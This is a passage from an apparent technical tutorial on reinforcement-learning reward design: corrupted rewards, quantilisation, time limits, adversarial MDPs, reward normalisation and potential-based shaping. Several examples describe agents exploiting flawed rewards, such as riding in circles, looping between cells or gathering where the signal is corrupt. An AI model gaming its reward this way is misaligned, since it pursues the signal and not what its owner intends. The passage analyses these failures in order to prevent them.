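Cross-checking solves this problem. If the agent can learn about a state from a place known to be safe, or from more than 2q different places, where q is the maximum number that give false reports, it can work out the true reward and its average regret falls to zero. For example, if at most one place gives false reports, at least two of any three reports must be right. Careful human evaluations made in a safe laboratory could meet this condition. Watching a supervisor act may not, because the supervisor's actions mostly provide information about nearby states.

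An agent that can't cross-check its rewards can limit the damage from corrupt ones by quantilisation, which means choosing at random among all states whose received reward is above a threshold δ. If the agent can stay in any state and enough states have high rewards, its average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))², where q is the number of corrupt states and |S| is the total number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

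Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile, which gave a signal of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps, with δ = 0.8.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilisation | Expected from an even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
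| 4 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The last column assumes that the agent chooses evenly among the corrupt tile and the goals. With one goal, the result is far below the value in that column, so the agent probably wasn't choosing evenly. A threshold of 0.2 raised the true reward in that case to 0.38.

Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the state is hidden as well, or when the agent can influence the corruption over time. Later work on monitored MDPs doesn't settle either question. Its framework allows a monitor that alters rewards, but its guarantees hold only for a truthful one.

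### Checking which model a problem needs

A designer can first check whether the reward log records missing rewards as zeros. If it does, the log has to distinguish them from real zeros before any of these methods can work. If some rewards are missing, the designer can then check whether the agent's actions affect which ones it sees. If they do, or if seeing a reward carries a penalty, the problem needs a monitored MDP. Otherwise, an ordinary MDP with a learned reward model may be enough, provided that bad rewards are no more likely to go missing than good ones.

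The designer should also list the state-action pairs whose rewards never appear in the log and check whether any monitor setting could reveal them. If none could, the designer has to either assume the worst, which requires a realistic lower limit on the reward, or generalise from similar cases. Generalising requires a test on cases that look familiar but have different rewards, as the cacti did.

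Missing reward values are easy to count, but finding wrong ones requires an independent measurement of the true reward. The owner can take this measurement on a random sample of steps, plus extra steps from the states where the agent receives its highest rewards, since a trained agent tends to gather where the signal is too high. Errors that average out to zero in each state are noise, but errors that recur in particular states should be modeled as a corrupted-reward MDP, and the designer then needs either cross-checks or a limit on how many states could be affected. If the signal matches the written reward everywhere and the owner still dislikes what the agent does, as with the boat, the sensors are fine and the owner needs to rewrite the reward.

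## Rewards that change over time

A reward function that matches what the owner wants today can be wrong next month because prices have risen or a lease has ended. The training program can also rescale the rewards as it runs. Most MDP theory assumes that the reward function stays fixed.

### What stationarity guarantees

A reward function is stationary if r(s,a,s') gives the same result for the same inputs on day 1 and day 1,000. The rewards received can still vary from day to day, because the state varies. Transitions are stationary if P(s'|s,a) stays the same over time, and a policy is stationary if it uses the same rule for choosing actions at every step.

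Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* that a finite MDP with γ below 1 and stationary rewards and transitions has a stationary, deterministic policy with the highest value from every state, even among policies that choose actions randomly or use the whole history.

To prove this, let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from s, and suppose the first step leads to s'. An agent that had just started in s' could do whatever this agent does next, so the best future is worth γV*(s'), however the agent reached s'. Let the agent follow a rule that always picks the action with the highest r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V*(s'). Following this rule for one step and then continuing optimally achieves V*(s), and so does following it for n steps first. The value of the continuation has weight γⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so following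 the rule forever also achieves V*(s).

A similar theorem holds for the average reward per step if every deterministic stationary policy settles into a single group of recurring states. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) extends it to preferences between pairs of outcomes, where the best policy can still be stationary but may have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

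### Deadlines

Suppose the warehouse rents out its loading bay. A one-day rental pays 1. A two-day rental pays 0 on the first day and 3 on the second. The warehouse will close on a known date, and there is no discounting. The table gives the highest total reward for each choice when the bay is free.

| Days left | One-day rental first | Two-day rental first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
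| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

The two-day rental is better with two days left, and the one-day rental is better with one day left. The bay is free in both cases, so the best action depends on the time left as well as the state. Over three days, a manager who always chooses the same kind of rental earns 3, while one who takes the time left into account earns 4.

The theorem fails here because tomorrow's problem is one day shorter than today's. A constant daily risk of closure would not cause this difficulty, because the chance of staying open for any given number of further days would be the same every morning before closure.

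The fix is to make the number of days left part of the state. A planner can then start from the last day and work backwards, as in the table. Agarwal and colleagues note that storing a separate policy for each of H steps takes about H times as much memory, so in practice people usually include the time in the agent's state. The same fix works for any known schedule, such as higher prices on Saturdays.

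### Training cut-offs

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps only to restart the agent somewhere else. The task itself has no deadline. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the two cases need different updates. On the last step, the target for the value estimate should be

real deadline: r

training cut-off: r + γv(s'),

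where v(s') is the current estimate for the state in which the episode stopped. Using an estimate in the target in this way is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a task with a single state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.95, the state's value is 20. If training stops every 20 steps and the program treats each stop as a real ending, one update in 20 has a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.95v, where v is the current estimate. The estimate then settles where v = 1 + 0.95 × 0.95v, at about 10.3. Bootstrapping at a real deadline is the opposite mistake and just as bad, since the agent would start a two-day rental on the last day.

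Pardo and colleagues compared three versions of Q-learning on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 per move and three steps per episode. The version given the remaining time as input learned to stay put when it couldn't reach a goal. The version that bootstrapped at the cut-off learned to head for the goal worth 50. The ordinary version, with neither change, headed for the nearest goal even when it had too little time to reach it, which suits neither the three-step task nor the same task without a time limit.

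They also tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks with a time limit. With γ = 0.99, ordinary PPO often matched a version given the remaining time at first, then levelled off. Agents that perform better reach the time limit more often, so they get more contradictory updates. With γ = 1, ordinary PPO often got drastically worse during training. A one-legged robot given the remaining time learned to leap forward just before the end, which is ideal for a race but would make it fall if the run continued. A robot trained with bootstrapping instead, on 200-step episodes, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

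*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for agents that learn from stored experience to bootstrap when an episode reaches a time limit, but not when it truly ends. The library *rl-triton* (2026) implements this distinction, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the most consequential implementation detail.

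Time limits are still easy to handle incorrectly. Simulators often reset automatically and report the first state of the next episode as the "next state". Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, therefore save the state from just before the reset. They also recompute its value whenever they reuse the step, because a saved value goes out of date as the agent learns. With this and several other changes, soft actor-critic matched PPO's performance on seven legged robots. The experiment doesn't isolate how much of the improvement came from the handling of time limits.

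Another option is to run each episode past its nominal end until the missing rewards hardly matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the error after n extra steps by r_max γⁿ/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, the bound falls below 0.1 after 104 extra steps.

Neither method helps if the only reward comes at the end and every episode stops too early to receive it. In a language-model example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer, so every answer failed the check and the model had nothing to learn from. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off only about 3% of answers, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3.

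### Rewards that change unpredictably

If rewards change on a known schedule, the schedule can be included in the state, but this isn't possible for changes that aren't known in advance, such as tomorrow's market price. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) studies an agent that learns each step's reward function only after it has acted. It then sees the whole function, including the rewards for states it wasn't in. The transitions are fixed and known, but an adversary may choose the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. One of the paper's examples is a store manager who knows the distribution of demand but faces changing prices and storage costs.

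No policy can be optimal in advance here, so performance is again measured by regret, defined here as the shortfall from the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. This is a weaker standard than optimality. If one action gives a reward of 1 on odd days and another gives 1 on even days, the best fixed policy averages 0.5 a day. An agent that also averages 0.5 has no regret, even though it would average 1 by alternating between the two actions.

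One could treat every deterministic policy as an expert and gradually shift towards those that have done well, but 20 states and 3 actions already give about 3.5 billion policies. Even-Dar and colleagues instead put a small learner in each state:

1. Each learner keeps a probability for every action in its state, and together these probabilities form the policy.
2. After each step, the program uses the new reward function to calculate the value of every action in every state, assuming that the agent follows the current policy afterwards.
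3. Each learner raises the probabilities of the actions with higher values.

This works because the difference between two policies' average rewards is an average of differences in action values, one for each state. If every learner has low regret for its own state, the whole policy does too. The agent's position also depends on its earlier policies, but the probabilities change slowly enough to keep this effect small. After T steps, the agent's average reward falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

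4τ²√(ln|A|/T) + √(3τ ln|A|/T) + 4τ/T,

where |A| is the number of actions and τ is the mixing time, which measures how long the starting state continues to matter. Under any policy, each step must multiply the difference between two distributions over states by at most e^(−1/τ).

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound. In the warehouse, the multiplier is at most 0.75, so τ is about 3.5. The shortfall is then guaranteed to be at most 0.54 per day after 10,000 days and 0.054 per day after a million. These limits cover the worst possible sequence of rewards, and an owner would normally expect to do much better.

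Later work removes the assumption that the agent knows the transitions. In the usual version, rewards change between episodes of H steps, and S is the total number of states across all steps. Over T episodes, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than H√(S|A|T). The best earlier upper bounds were larger by a factor of √S or H^1.5. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) proves an upper bound that matches the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, for an agent that sees only the rewards it receives.

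Their bound also contains a large term that hardly depends on T. For a warehouse that starts each week empty, this term is about 170 million, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a week's regret can't exceed 7. I therefore estimate that the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret for roughly the first 25 million weeks, and that its growth rate has no practical benefit at realistic lengths.

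Policy optimisation, the family of methods that includes PPO, still has a gap between its proven regret and the limit. In *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026) prove a regret bound of √(H³S|A|T) when the agent sees the full reward function after each episode. This bound is a factor of √H above the limit.

All these results require fixed transitions. In *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004), an early version of their work, Even-Dar and colleagues show that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transitions change too. For one such case, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) proves a bound of √(|A|^H S T), which grows exponentially with the episode length H.

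### Rewards that change because of training

The training program can change the reward even if the world stays the same. With a fixed reward, each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge. If the reward changes by up to δ between sweeps, the correct values can move by up to δ/(1 − γ) each time. The error still shrinks to zero if the changes do. Otherwise it may never disappear, though it eventually falls to δ/(1 − γ)² or less. With γ = 0.95, this limit is 400δ, so a change of 0.001 per sweep can leave an error of up to 0.4.

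**Running normalisation** divides each reward by a running estimate of how much rewards vary. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but changing that number during training can mislead the agent. Suppose action A has an estimated value of 20 and action B, which the agent rarely tries, has 19. If the divisor doubles, the estimate for A falls towards 10 as the agent uses it, while the estimate for B stays at 19. The agent switches to B until that estimate falls as well, and the original return dips in the learning curves. The normalised return may also stay flat while the original return rises, so the designer should plot the original. The program should also store the original rewards and rescale them when it uses them.

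Subtracting a running average from the reward is riskier because it can make rewards negative. An agent that can end the episode may then do better by ending it early, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example.

**Novelty bonuses** reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. A common form is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to s. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The total reward depends on the visit counts as well as the state, so the theorem about stationary policies doesn't apply. Adding the counts to the state would fix this in principle, but the agent would then never see the same state twice. Q-learning can still converge to the right values for the task if the bonus fades to zero and the agent keeps trying every action.

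It helps to plot the task return and the novelty bonus separately, because their sum can fall while the agent gets better at the task. If the task return drops as the bonus fades, the agent probably relied on the bonus to reach rewards. If the task return never rises and the bonus stays high, the agent may be exploring without learning the task.

**Retrained reward models** keep the reward fixed between updates and then change it suddenly. The usual guarantees apply within each interval, but the agent may not have time to converge before the next update. The learning curve jumps when the model changes, even if the agent behaves as before. To see whether the agent has improved, the designer can score the same saved episodes with both versions of the model, and score old and new behaviour with a single version. Rewards in stored experience also need to be recomputed.

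The regret bounds above don't apply when the reward model is retrained on the agent's behaviour. Li and Tsuchiya, and Schlisselberg and colleagues, assume that the adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, but a retrained model gives later rewards that depend on what the agent did. Penalties that depend on the current policy, which are common in language-model training, violate the same assumption.

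### Telling a changing reward from a missing state variable

A fixed reward can appear to change when the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the office robot earns 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 without it, but the log doesn't record the coffee. Early in training, the robot brings coffee on half of its visits, and later on 90%. The average reward for the same move rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It would rise by the same amount if the robot still brought coffee half the time and the owner raised the reward to 1.8. As with noisy rewards, splitting the log by whether the robot had visited the coffee machine distinguishes the two cases.

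| Cause | Average, early and late | With coffee, early and late | Without coffee, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot brings coffee more often | 0.5, 0.9 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The owner pays more | 0.5, 0.9 | 1, 1.8 | 0, 0 |

A designer who can run the reward program can test more directly whether the reward rule has changed, by saving a set of complete histories, including everything the program reads, and scoring them again at regular intervals. If the scores change by more than the program's usual randomness, the rule has changed. Otherwise, the rule is fixed, and the designer can look for a missing variable instead.

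When only logged data is available, a statistical test can help detect change. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the best action values differ before and after each of several possible dates, then trains on the data since the most recent change. The paper applies this method to a study that sent medical interns phone prompts to be more active, with step counts as the reward. People can get used to such prompts or tire of them, so a message that helps at first may later do harm. For some medical specialties, allowing for change raised the estimated daily step count by about 100 steps per person.

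The test assumes that the state has the Markov property, so the designer should check that first and, if necessary, add earlier measurements to the state. The test also can't distinguish a change in the rewards from a change in the transitions, because the action values depend on both.

Any changing reward becomes stationary if the state includes the date, but that helps only if the agent can reuse what it learns. For example, it can learn which rewards to expect on Saturdays because Saturdays recur. For a one-off change, it is usually better to drop or down-weight the old data, since a particular date never recurs.

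## Adding to a reward without changing the best policy

If the only reward comes at the goal, an agent has nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Like novelty bonuses, these added rewards can change which policy is best.

A corridor with three cells (start, middle and goal) shows how an added reward can change the best policy. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the agent can go on to the goal or back to the start. If the designer adds 0.3 for entering the middle cell from the start, walking straight to the goal earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Going back and forth forever earns 0.3 on every second step, for a total of 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.58. The best policy is therefore never to reach the goal. A bonus below about 0.21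 would not change the best policy here, but the designer has to solve the problem to find that limit.

Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, as Klassen recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

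### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell published the standard solution in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds this term to the reward:

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses that gain when it leaves. The designer can keep the 0.3 for entering the middle cell by setting Φ to 1/3 there and 0 in the other two cells. Leaving the middle cell in either direction then reduces the reward by 1/3.

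| Behaviour from the start | Return without additions | Return with the bonus | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.9 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

The shaping terms along a path add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the process never ends, and γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping then changes the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

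The effect on action values follows from the Bellman equation. Let q*(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of its Bellman equation, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s') on the right, gives

q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_a' (q*(s',a') − Φ(s'))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. In the middle cell, the value of going on falls from 1 to 0.67 and the value of going back falls from 0.81 to 0.48, so the difference remains 0.19. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the values of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

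Potential-based shaping shifts the returns of all trajectories from a given starting state by the same constant, so it also leaves the spread of those returns unchanged. Averaging the reward over the next state can change the spread. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that only potential-based shaping shifts returns in this way.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. In the corridor, it is 0.9 at the start and 1 in the middle. Both correct moves then give a reward of 0 and going back gives −0.19, so an agent that looks only one step ahead makes the right choice. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice Φ is an estimate. In one grid, Ng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 per step, and moves succeeded about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided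 by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect flags in order, so they included the number collected in the state and made the potential depend on it.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes Wiewiora's result that Q-learning with a table of values learns the same way whether the designer adds the shaping term or starts each estimate q(s,a) at Φ(s) instead of 0. The potential therefore helps by giving the agent a first guess at the values. This equivalence holds if the agent chooses actions by comparing their values, as most Q-learning agents do.

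### Why the shaping term needs the next state

In the warehouse, the optimal values rise by about 3 with each item in stock, so Φ(s) = 3s is a reasonable potential. With γ = 0.95, ordering 2 items at stock 0 adds 0, 2.85 or 5.7 to the reward, depending on the next morning's stock. A program that accepts only r(s,a) needs the average of these numbers:

γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s) = 2.85.

The designer must know the transition probabilities to calculate this average. Like any averaged reward, it goes out of date when demand changes. In the earlier slump example, the correct average is about 4.85, so a program that keeps adding 2.85 is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so r(s,a) is enough.

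A reward on states alone usually can't include the shaping term. At stock 0, ordering nothing adds 0 and ordering 2 adds 2.85 on average, so no function of stock can match both. A state reward can include the term only if all actions in a state lead to the same average potential. The corridor meets this condition because both neighbours of the middle cell have a potential of 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) points out that a constant potential also works if the task never ends, since it adds the same number to every reward.

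### How episodes end

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and it can depend on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with zero reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

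Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 solves the problem. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward on the last step to 0, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the state before the terminal one remains.

This rule also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in some tasks but not in others. In a task that never ends, subtracting 3 from every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of 3/(1 − γ). If the task can end, the potential has to drop to 0 in the terminal state. Subtracting 3 from every reward leaves out that correction, which is why it changed the best action in Wyeth and Hutter's example.

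At a real deadline, the last state is terminal and its potential must be 0, even if the same state has a nonzero potential earlier in the episode. At a training cut-off, the program should keep the ordinary potential and bootstrap. The shaped value estimate for the last state is lower by Φ(s'), and the γΦ(s') in the reward cancels this difference once it is discounted. Setting the potential to 0 while bootstrapping would make the target wrong by γΦ(s').

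### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this preserves the optimal policies if the shaping term at step k is

γΦ_{k+1}(s') − Φ_k(s),

where Φ_k is the version in use at step k. The terms still cancel because the program uses the same version when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. Suppose the potential of the middle cell falls from 1/3 to 0 while the agent is there. If the program used the old version on entry and the new one on exit, the agent would keep the 0.3 and could profit from the change.

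Bahrpeyma warns that when an agent learns from stored experience, updating only one of the two potentials in a step breaks the cancellation. If the program recomputes both with the current potential, each update uses ordinary potential-based shaping, but the values the agent is learning keep changing.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result to keep improving its potential throughout training, and sets the potential to 0 in terminal states. The result is less helpful when the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates. Bahrpeyma explains that any guarantee then applies to a larger problem whose state includes those estimates, not to the original MDP.

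### Are other bonuses ever safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates in full. If a bonus F(s,a,s') is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. The theorem assumes a designer who knows nothing about the environment or the task reward. In a particular environment, a bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless. For example, a bonus of 0.2 in the corridor leaves the best policy unchanged.

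Designers usually know something about the environment, for example that a robot can't jump across a grid. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential-based shaping can still be the only safe addition when the designer knows which transitions are impossible but not the probabilities of the others. This holds if, whenever a state has two possible successors, two different actions might lead to them. A grid with walls in unknown places fits this description. The result still requires an unknown task reward, a bounded potential and an endless process.

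Their work also provides a test for a proposed bonus. Under potential-based shaping, all two-step paths with the same start and end earn the same discounted total bonus. If the corridor agent can also stand still, it can spend two steps at the start and earn nothing, or visit the middle cell and return, earning 0.3. These totals differ, so the bonus isn't potential-based. If any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves to a common state, then a bonus that passes the test for every pair of two-step paths with the same start and end is potential-based.

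*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies the theory to rewards written by language models. These rewards don't have the required form, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A bonus that the agent can collect only once prevents the corridor loop, but it can still favour a longer route that passes the milestone. Bonuses given on every step can reward the agent for delaying the end of the episode.

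Recent methods correct other kinds of bonus so that they don't change the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts novelty bonuses to a form that preserves the optimal policies, even when the bonuses depend on history. According to the paper, an earlier method for converting arbitrary rewards preserves optimality only for the first action of an episode. Bahrpeyma describes a more general method, Generalized Reward Matching, which cancels every bonus before the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 0.3 one step later means subtracting 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, as in the corridor.

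Another method, ADOPS (2025), adjusts the bonus only where it would change which actions are optimal. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, it kept the benefit of novelty bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than using no bonus. ADOPS calculates its corrections from the agent's value estimates, so errors in those estimates can make the corrections wrong.

### Which changes preserve which rankings

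Skalse and colleagues study changes to the whole reward function, including ones that aren't additions chosen by a designer. Besides potential-based shaping, two changes are particularly important:

- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.
- **S'-redistribution** replaces r₁ with any r₂ that has the same average over next states, so that Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) r₁(s,a,s') = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) r₂(s,a,s') for every s and a.

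S'-redistribution can also change the rewards of impossible transitions to any values. If rewards aren't allowed to depend on the next state, it leaves them unchanged.

In a given environment with a given γ, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if potential-based shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states this result, based on a proof in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

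Many more changes preserve just the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues show that the designer can pick any function Ψ of the state as the new optimal value function. The new reward r₂ then has to satisfy

Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [r₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward.

In the warehouse, suppose the owner pays 1 for the best order at stock 1, 0.01 for the best order at other stock levels, and nothing for other orders. The best policy is still to order 2 when the warehouse is empty and nothing otherwise. But the ranking of two worse managers reverses:

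| Manager, starting with no stock | Return in profit | Return with the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always fills the warehouse | 38 | 0.1 |
| Orders 1 when it is empty, otherwise nothing | 23.75 | 4.75 |

This matters because a learning agent often doesn't reach the best policy. If it settled for one of these two instead, the new reward would lead it to choose the less profitable one.

A trajectory ranking compares individual sequences of states and actions, without averaging over random outcomes. Complete trajectories begin in a possible starting state and go on forever, while fragments can start and stop anywhere. The next table shows how each change affects the different rankings.

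| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Ranking of policies | Ranking of complete trajectories | Ranking of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | same | same | same | same |
| Shaping, equal potential in all starting states | same | same | same | can change |
| Shaping, unequal potentials in starting states | same | same | can change | can change |
| S'-redistribution | same | same | can change | can change |
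| Other changes that preserve optimal actions | same | can change | can change | can change |

Shaping affects the total reward of a trajectory fragment because the potential of the last state remains in the sum. Skalse and colleagues don't fully characterise which changes preserve the ranking of complete trajectories. For lotteries over complete trajectories, they show that the ranking is preserved only by scaling the reward by a positive constant, shaping with a potential that is the same in every starting state, changing rewards the agent can never reach, or a combination of these.

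Positive scaling can still affect an agent that chooses actions randomly, with probabilities that depend on their values. Under the common exponential rule, doubling every reward makes the agent choose the better actions more often. Shaping and S'-redistribution leave these probabilities unchanged.

S'-redistribution also depends on the transition probabilities, whereas shaping with r(s,a,s') works for any transition probabilities. For an order of 2 at stock 0, replacing the rewards of 8, 0 and −8 with −10, 0 and 10 keeps the average at 0 under the original demand. After the slump, the original rewards average −5.6 and the replacements average 7. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change, a redistribution that keeps the old average can produce any new one, which is a serious problem for rewards inferred from behaviour.

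### How shaping affects learning

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested how much the choice of potential matters in practice. They trained PPO on 9-by-9 grids crossed by a line of wall or lava with one opening. The agent had no memory and saw only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 cells around it. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest open path. They also tried a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance, with no penalty for increasing it. The table shows the success rate averaged over training, with 10 runs for each entry.

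| Added reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Bonus for progress | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

All 20 agents with the progress bonus failed, and nearly all their test episodes ended in loops. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could give a discounted total reward of about 2.0, while reaching the goal gave at most 1. The shortest-path potential helped on the lava grid because it led the agent to the opening, which agents without shaping often failed to find. The evidence for this benefit is borderline with the larger view and stronger with the smaller one.

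Setting terminal potentials to 0 had the side effect of giving an immediate bonus for stepping into lava, because doing so raised the potential from a negative value to 0. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The total shaping reward is the same whether an episode ends in lava or at the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But during the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

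On the wall grid with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, though every agent without shaping did. A negative potential gives a small positive reward for standing still, because γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s). In the failed runs, episodes that timed out had a higher undiscounted total reward than episodes that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative. Two of 10 agents still never learned, so the positive reward for standing still can't alone explain the failures.

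Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 study by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved deep reinforcement learning. Both studies show that a change can leave the best policy the same and still affect whether an agent finds it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used only one PPO configuration and two small tasks, and they rescaled rewards during training. The same potentials may therefore work better or worse with other settings.

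## Inferring a reward from behaviour

A warehouse owner who can't write down a reward may still employ a manager who runs the warehouse well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the search for a reward that would explain such an expert's behaviour. Engineers use it to derive rewards from the behaviour of expert drivers and helicopter pilots. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice and use it to estimate, for example, what workers value in a job from the offers they accept. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard models in the two fields are the same.

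In this model, the expert takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones:

π(a|s) = exp q(s,a) / Σ_a' exp q(s,a')

Economists attribute the variation to private influences that the observer can't see. Computer scientists assume that the expert gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, which also counts towards q. Either way, the observer can work out differences in value from how often the expert takes each action. If a manager with 1 item in stock orders nothing on 80% of mornings and 1 item on 20%, the value of ordering nothing must be ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than the value of ordering 1 item.

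### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The manager's choices give two such differences at stock 0, where there are three possible orders, and one at stock 1. A reward on states and actions has six numbers, so these three differences leave three of them free. Kang restates a 2002 theorem by the economists Magnac and Thesmar: two rewards r(s,a) produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, averaged over next states. The three free numbers are the potentials of the three stock levels. A reward on transitions has 14 numbers, and 11 of them are free because S'-redistribution also leaves the behaviour unchanged.

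An expert who never makes mistakes reveals even less about the reward. A reward of 0 for everything makes every action optimal, so it fits any such expert's behaviour.

If the new agent will work in the expert's environment with the same discount factor, the free numbers don't matter, because shaping and S'-redistribution don't change the ranking of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens when the assumed model of the expert is wrong. With a closely related model that applies the exponential rule to ordinary optimal values, an observer can misjudge the amount of noise and still get the right ranking. Other errors can make the ranking wrong, but the observer still gets the best policy right as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

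### The case for rewards on states alone

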